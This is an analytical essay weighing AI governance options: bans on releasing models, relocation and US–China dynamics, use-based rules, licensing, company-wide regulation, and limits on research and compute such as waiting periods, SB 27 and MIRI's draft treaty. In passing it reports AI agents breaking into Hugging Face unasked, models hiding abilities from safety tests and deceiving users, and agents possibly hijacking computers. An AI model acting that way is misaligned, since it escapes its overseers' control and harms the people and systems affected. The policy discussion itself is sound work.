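If the leading closed developers stopped releasing models and everyone else continued, the public might get similar general abilities about three months later than otherwise, and similar hacking abilities about half a year later. Each later generation would be delayed by the same amount. These delays would have some value, especially if defenders had early access, but they are much shorter than people may imagine when they hear that a company is withholding a dangerous model.

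The delay might be longer in practice. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, and it couldn't distill unreleased models. Benchmarks can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is in everyday work. But customers and investors would move to the companies that were still selling, giving those companies more money to catch up.

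A limit tends to become harder to keep when only some developers keep it. After three months, a company could truthfully tell its regulator that comparable models were available to anyone and that its restraint was mostly helping competitors. Anthropic released Claude in 2023 for a similar reason, and no law prevented it.

### Moving abroad

A developer could also move to a country without the rule. Moving the weights is easy, but moving the staff is harder, and moving tens of thousands of chips is harder still. The chips need buildings and huge amounts of power, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced ones. A company that has invested heavily in data centres can't leave quickly, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on American ones, starting in Texas and New York.

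Countries usually keep some power over companies that leave, because they can apply their rules to anyone who sells to their residents. A company that moves to escape a safety test still has to pass it to sell to its old customers. A complete ban on release removes this power. Suppose a company makes 60 per cent of its sales at home and 40 per cent abroad. Under an ordinary rule, it would lose the 60 per cent if it left and refused to comply. Under a ban that covers all customers, it loses everything if it stays and might recover the 40 per cent if it leaves.

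Relocation becomes more tempting the longer a ban lasts. A government could respond by forbidding developers to export the weights of unreleased models and asking allies not to host companies that leave, but it couldn't easily stop researchers from taking their knowledge abroad.

### The United States and China

A government considering a ban also has to consider what other governments will do. The United States and China have agreed on a few things about AI, none of which restricts training or release. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima a year later that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise required little change, because neither government was openly planning to give the decision to a machine, and it included no inspections. China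 signed the joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States did not.

Both countries would lose much more from a joint limit on release. American companies would lose most of their revenue. Chinese companies would lose the foreign users they attract by giving away their weights, as well as the chance to distill new American models. Since the American companies are ahead, China might suspect that the United States wanted to protect its lead while American agencies used the best models in private. American officials would likewise suspect Chinese agencies of using the best models in private.

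China already has a domestic rule of roughly this kind. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, many of which must pass a security assessment. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The government designed them largely to control what people can read, so they are weak evidence that it would limit exports of open-weight models for safety reasons.

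An agreement that covered only general release would still be easier to reach than one that covered training. Each government could keep using its strongest models and easily check for public releases, though not for secret sales to a few favoured companies. If one side suspected such sales, it could resume its own releases within days, so neither would risk falling far behind by trying the agreement first.

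## Is a limit on release enough, or must research be limited too?

A limit on release may be the easiest rule for governments to agree on, but it helps only if much of the danger comes from release. People disagree about whether it does, and they favour one of four approaches: regulating harmful uses, approving models before release, supervising the companies that build them, or limiting development itself.

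### Regulate harmful uses

Supporters of use-based regulation would regulate what people do with AI models rather than the models themselves. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum, bases much of its case on how easily models spread. As AI-Radar summarises it, anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences and limits on open weights burden the companies that obey them while less scrupulous ones get around them. The essay proposes setting duties according to the risk of each use instead.

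The investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in light regulation, compares AI models to hammers. The law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer, but doesn't separately regulate how hammers are made. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), adds that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody misuses it. If developers were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. Howard would regulate high-risk uses in areas like healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

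The argument about copying is strong for weights that are already public, but a developer can still control a model that has never left its computers. Rules for users also don't help much when a model does damage on its own, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan also note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its users could be the victims and have little ability to detect the problem.

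A supporter of use-based rules could reply that a company running its own model is also a user, so making it pay for any damage would cover internal deployment without restricting research. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $3 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. It is worth $3 billion to society, but only $300 million to a company with $300 billion to lose, so liability alone wouldn't persuade the company to take it. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough to ensure safety.

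Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

### Require approval at release

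Under a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act, a regulator would examine a finished model before millions of people could use it and before open-weight release made any mistake permanent. The developer would have a strong reason to cooperate, because it couldn't sell the model until the regulator approved it. Researchers could work without permission, and officials wouldn't have to decide which experiments were dangerous.

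A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool the model might use and every setting it might operate in. Some of those tools may not exist when the regulator approves the model. Customers can also change a model after its test. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by a researcher at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that removing a model's safeguards through extra training could cost as little as $200.

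The regulator could issue temporary licences and monitor models in use, much as Fortune's commentary recommends. This would work for a hosted model but would come too late for open weights.

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could judge even an unmodified model. Westover argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous work might continue "with a stamp of approval".

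A strict regulator could block the release of any model that its developer hadn't shown to be safe. If Westover is right, that would amount to an indefinite ban on releasing the most capable models, though developers could still use them internally.

### Regulate the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier developers as organisations, so the law wouldn't have to classify each model or use. In their example, the law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion without selling a product, would qualify if it spent more than a third of that on such work in a year.

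They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it. An AI company's safety similarly depends on more than its models. The company might let a spy steal a training method or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Two models that are fairly safe separately might also be dangerous together if one is a skilled agent and the other knows how to make a biological weapon.

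This approach avoids some difficult definitions. Lawmakers who set a threshold for training computation have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the computation used to generate training data. The threshold may also miss small but capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a 2024 California bill, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Under their approach, a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those dates, and nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

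In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also favours policy aimed at developers and the resources they control. Leicht worries that product rules focus on whether a product's harms are acceptable, which makes it hard to weigh those harms against benefits elsewhere.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting itself into five firms that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller companies. If costs fell as fast as GPT-2's did, a $1 billion project would cost about $10 million after five years. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They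 still think the leading companies would need special rules, because the most advanced models would pose new risks first.

A spending threshold also only determines which companies the law covers. If the law let those companies do research but not deploy models internally, someone would still have to tell the two apart. Company-wide regulation avoids this problem only if it works more like bank supervision, in which officials examine the whole business and order changes where they find weaknesses.

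### Limit development or research

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that governments should intervene before a dangerous model exists, by defining which systems are too risky to develop and requiring safety guarantees before development starts. It warns that a sufficiently capable model might recognise a safety test and hide what it can do, and that someone might steal a model its developer had decided was too dangerous to release. Future agents might also keep learning while they work, so a test after training wouldn't show how they would behave later.

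The think tank's examples are old, such as threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but the break-ins of summer 2026 make its argument much stronger. Westover adds that a company can discover a dangerous training method and have it stolen without ever building a dangerous model. Stopping only when a model fails a test is also risky, because by then it may be too late to avoid the danger.

#### Speed limits on self-improvement

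In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without stopping it, for two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would apply before release. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public was unacceptable. The laws would also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve later ones, and a government agency could extend that wait substantially.

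The waiting period is meant to draw a line partway along a spectrum of AI self-improvement. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor without human understanding or involvement, and the successor would do the same. Amodei considers this dangerous but thinks stopping all development is infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

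Some critics think this is far too little. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, whereas Amodei himself talks about gaining a year or two when he argues for slowing down. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

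Other critics think even a modest slowdown would help China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computation as China, an advantage that will matter more as AI does more of the research. That advantage shrinks if China pools its computers and American companies don't. If five companies shared the American total equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Racing also makes safety research harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each one.

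A waiting period needs a clear starting point. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could continue training it. An auditor could easily check the date but would still have to check how staff were using the model.

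Another proposal limits the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), this work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computation, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. This is almost the opposite of allowing research and restricting release, because the company can sell more while doing less research. The company could also afford this much more easily than a long ban on sales. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on computation would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

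Companies could also agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies wait to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

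California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 8 December 2026. The bill combines a cap on computation with a waiting period, and it would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in a year and trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both limits would begin in April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they list several weaknesses. For example, companies could do research with models below the threshold, and independent checks on their use of computation wouldn't begin until October 2028.

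#### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would go much further. Article VIII of its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), creates a category of "restricted research", which includes new training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

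Another version of the article also covers better AI chips, ways to train models on consumer hardware, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. An international body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to ban, and could change the boundary later. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

The main reason to limit research too is that better methods can undermine a limit on computation. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given model every year, after five years a developer could build, within the original limit, a model that would once have required 32 times that limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

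Enforcing such a ban would be very intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists monitoring researchers' computers as a possible measure. Even that wouldn't reveal secret government programmes if states refused to let inspectors see classified work. Rules for human researchers would also matter less if AI did the research. MIRI's supporters can point out that American law has restricted information from nuclear weapons research since 1946. But nuclear scientists needed rare materials to turn their knowledge into a bomb, while a new training method may need only computers that a company already owns. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face the constitutional obstacles that apply to classifying AI research.

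#### Which research is dangerous?

Limiting research doesn't avoid the problem of classification. Regulators would no longer have to separate research from deployment, but they would have to separate dangerous research from safety research and ordinary computer science. The same work can be both:

| Work | A safety or ordinary purpose | How it could make AI more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Fewer harmful answers | A more useful agent |
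| Studying how a model computes its answers | Detecting deception | Finding and correcting weak reasoning |
| Testing whether a model can do AI research | Warning of danger | Giving developers a score to improve |
| Multiplying large matrices faster | Better weather forecasts | Cheaper training |

A rule based on purpose would be easy to exploit, because a company can describe most of this work as safety research. Even honest researchers disagree about what the term covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but notes that people often exclude topics that fit this definition. A rule based on effects would be harder to exploit, but it would restrict a lot of useful safety work and require officials to predict what a project will discover.

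*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) concludes that a perfect classification isn't feasible. It proposes counting doubtful work as making AI more capable and largely ignoring projects that use little computation. This is sensible for slowing a company's overall progress, because a few mistakes wouldn't matter much. It is less suitable for banning particular ideas, since a small experiment could lead to an important discovery.

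Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish a breakdown of how it used its computation, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as harmless. An outside auditor would then verify the report. They think strong auditing could limit errors to about 6 per cent. If that meant 6 per cent of all the company's computation, a company with a 20 per cent cap could be using 26 per cent, almost a third more than allowed.

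Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research, including a waiting period, requires verified records of how companies allocate their compute, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Setting up these records early would help. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the details of a slowdown now, policymakers may later adopt a badly designed one.

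### One licensed institution

Governments could avoid some of this classification by confining frontier research to a single institution. Training a frontier model anywhere else would then be illegal whatever its purpose, as mining uranium would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Competing companies would also have less reason to rush.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the private sector may be unable to make very powerful AI safe. It proposes that the board of a central project set firm limits on what AI systems may do by themselves, with closer oversight as those systems speed up research. The central project would still need to set limits inside its own laboratories, though its inspectors would have only one organisation to watch.

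If a single institution did all frontier research, one bad decision could affect all of it, and there would be no competitor to show that another method was safer. The institution would also be an obvious target for spies. If it belonged to one country, other governments would have a strong reason to start their own. An international institution might reassure them, but they would have to agree on where to put the computers, who could use the models and what would happen if a member left. Licensing two or three institutions would preserve some competition and make it easier to compare safety methods, but it would require more inspections and renew some of the pressure to race.

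### Who would control unreleased models?

A ban on release could give a few organisations exclusive use of the most powerful models. The research cluster in the earlier example could run about 145,000 agents at once. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 600,000 people on 40-hour weeks. A company could use them to make money and influence politics while everyone else had older models. Westover and Sheffield note that giving outsiders access spreads both power and information about what models can do.

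One reply is that release doesn't share power equally either. Customers of a hosted model depend on a developer that can raise prices or cut them off. Open weights give people more independence, but they give it to criminals too, and users still need computers to run the model. A ban on general release could also allow access for universities, public agencies and people who defend important software.

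These exceptions would help, but they wouldn't solve the problem if the developer kept unrestricted use of the model and chose who else could have it. The concentration-of-power objection is strongest against a ban on all release that leaves internal deployment unrestricted. Limiting internal use as well would reduce the developer's advantage. A waiting period like SB 27's could even reverse part of that advantage, because customers could use a new model before the developer's researchers were allowed to use it to build the next one.

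A single institution would concentrate power even more, and a government that exempted its own agencies from a ban could gain a dangerous advantage over its citizens. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has argued that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. A government monopoly would technically comply with that principle, but courts, legislators and outside inspectors would still need enough information to challenge it.

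### What would settle the disagreement?

Much of the disagreement is about where serious harm is likely to begin. If it comes mainly from customers and criminals, rules on use and release could prevent most of it. The summer's break-ins show that harm can begin during development, although Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. A much more damaging incident would strengthen the case for limiting development, especially if ordinary security precautions couldn't have prevented it.

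The speed of AI research matters too. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At twice the old speed, a developer that kept a model internal for six months would make what used to be a year's progress before a regulator tested the model for release, and at ten times the old speed it would make five years' progress.

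Approval would be much more attractive if safety tests reliably predicted how models behave in real work. Researchers could check this by recording predictions of each model's behavior before internal deployment and comparing them with what the model later did. If the predictions were often wrong, a fixed delay or a cap on research would be safer than relying on the tests.

Regulating only the largest companies makes sense while only they can build the most dangerous models. If a company could build one for $10 million, governments would have to rely more on laws against harmful uses and on stronger defences.

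Limits on research depend on whether auditors can agree on which projects the limits cover. To test this, two independent teams could classify the same few hundred projects using the same computing records. A cap might be workable if they disagreed about one project in 50, but if they disagreed about one in three, companies could easily relabel forbidden work and regulators would struggle to prove it.
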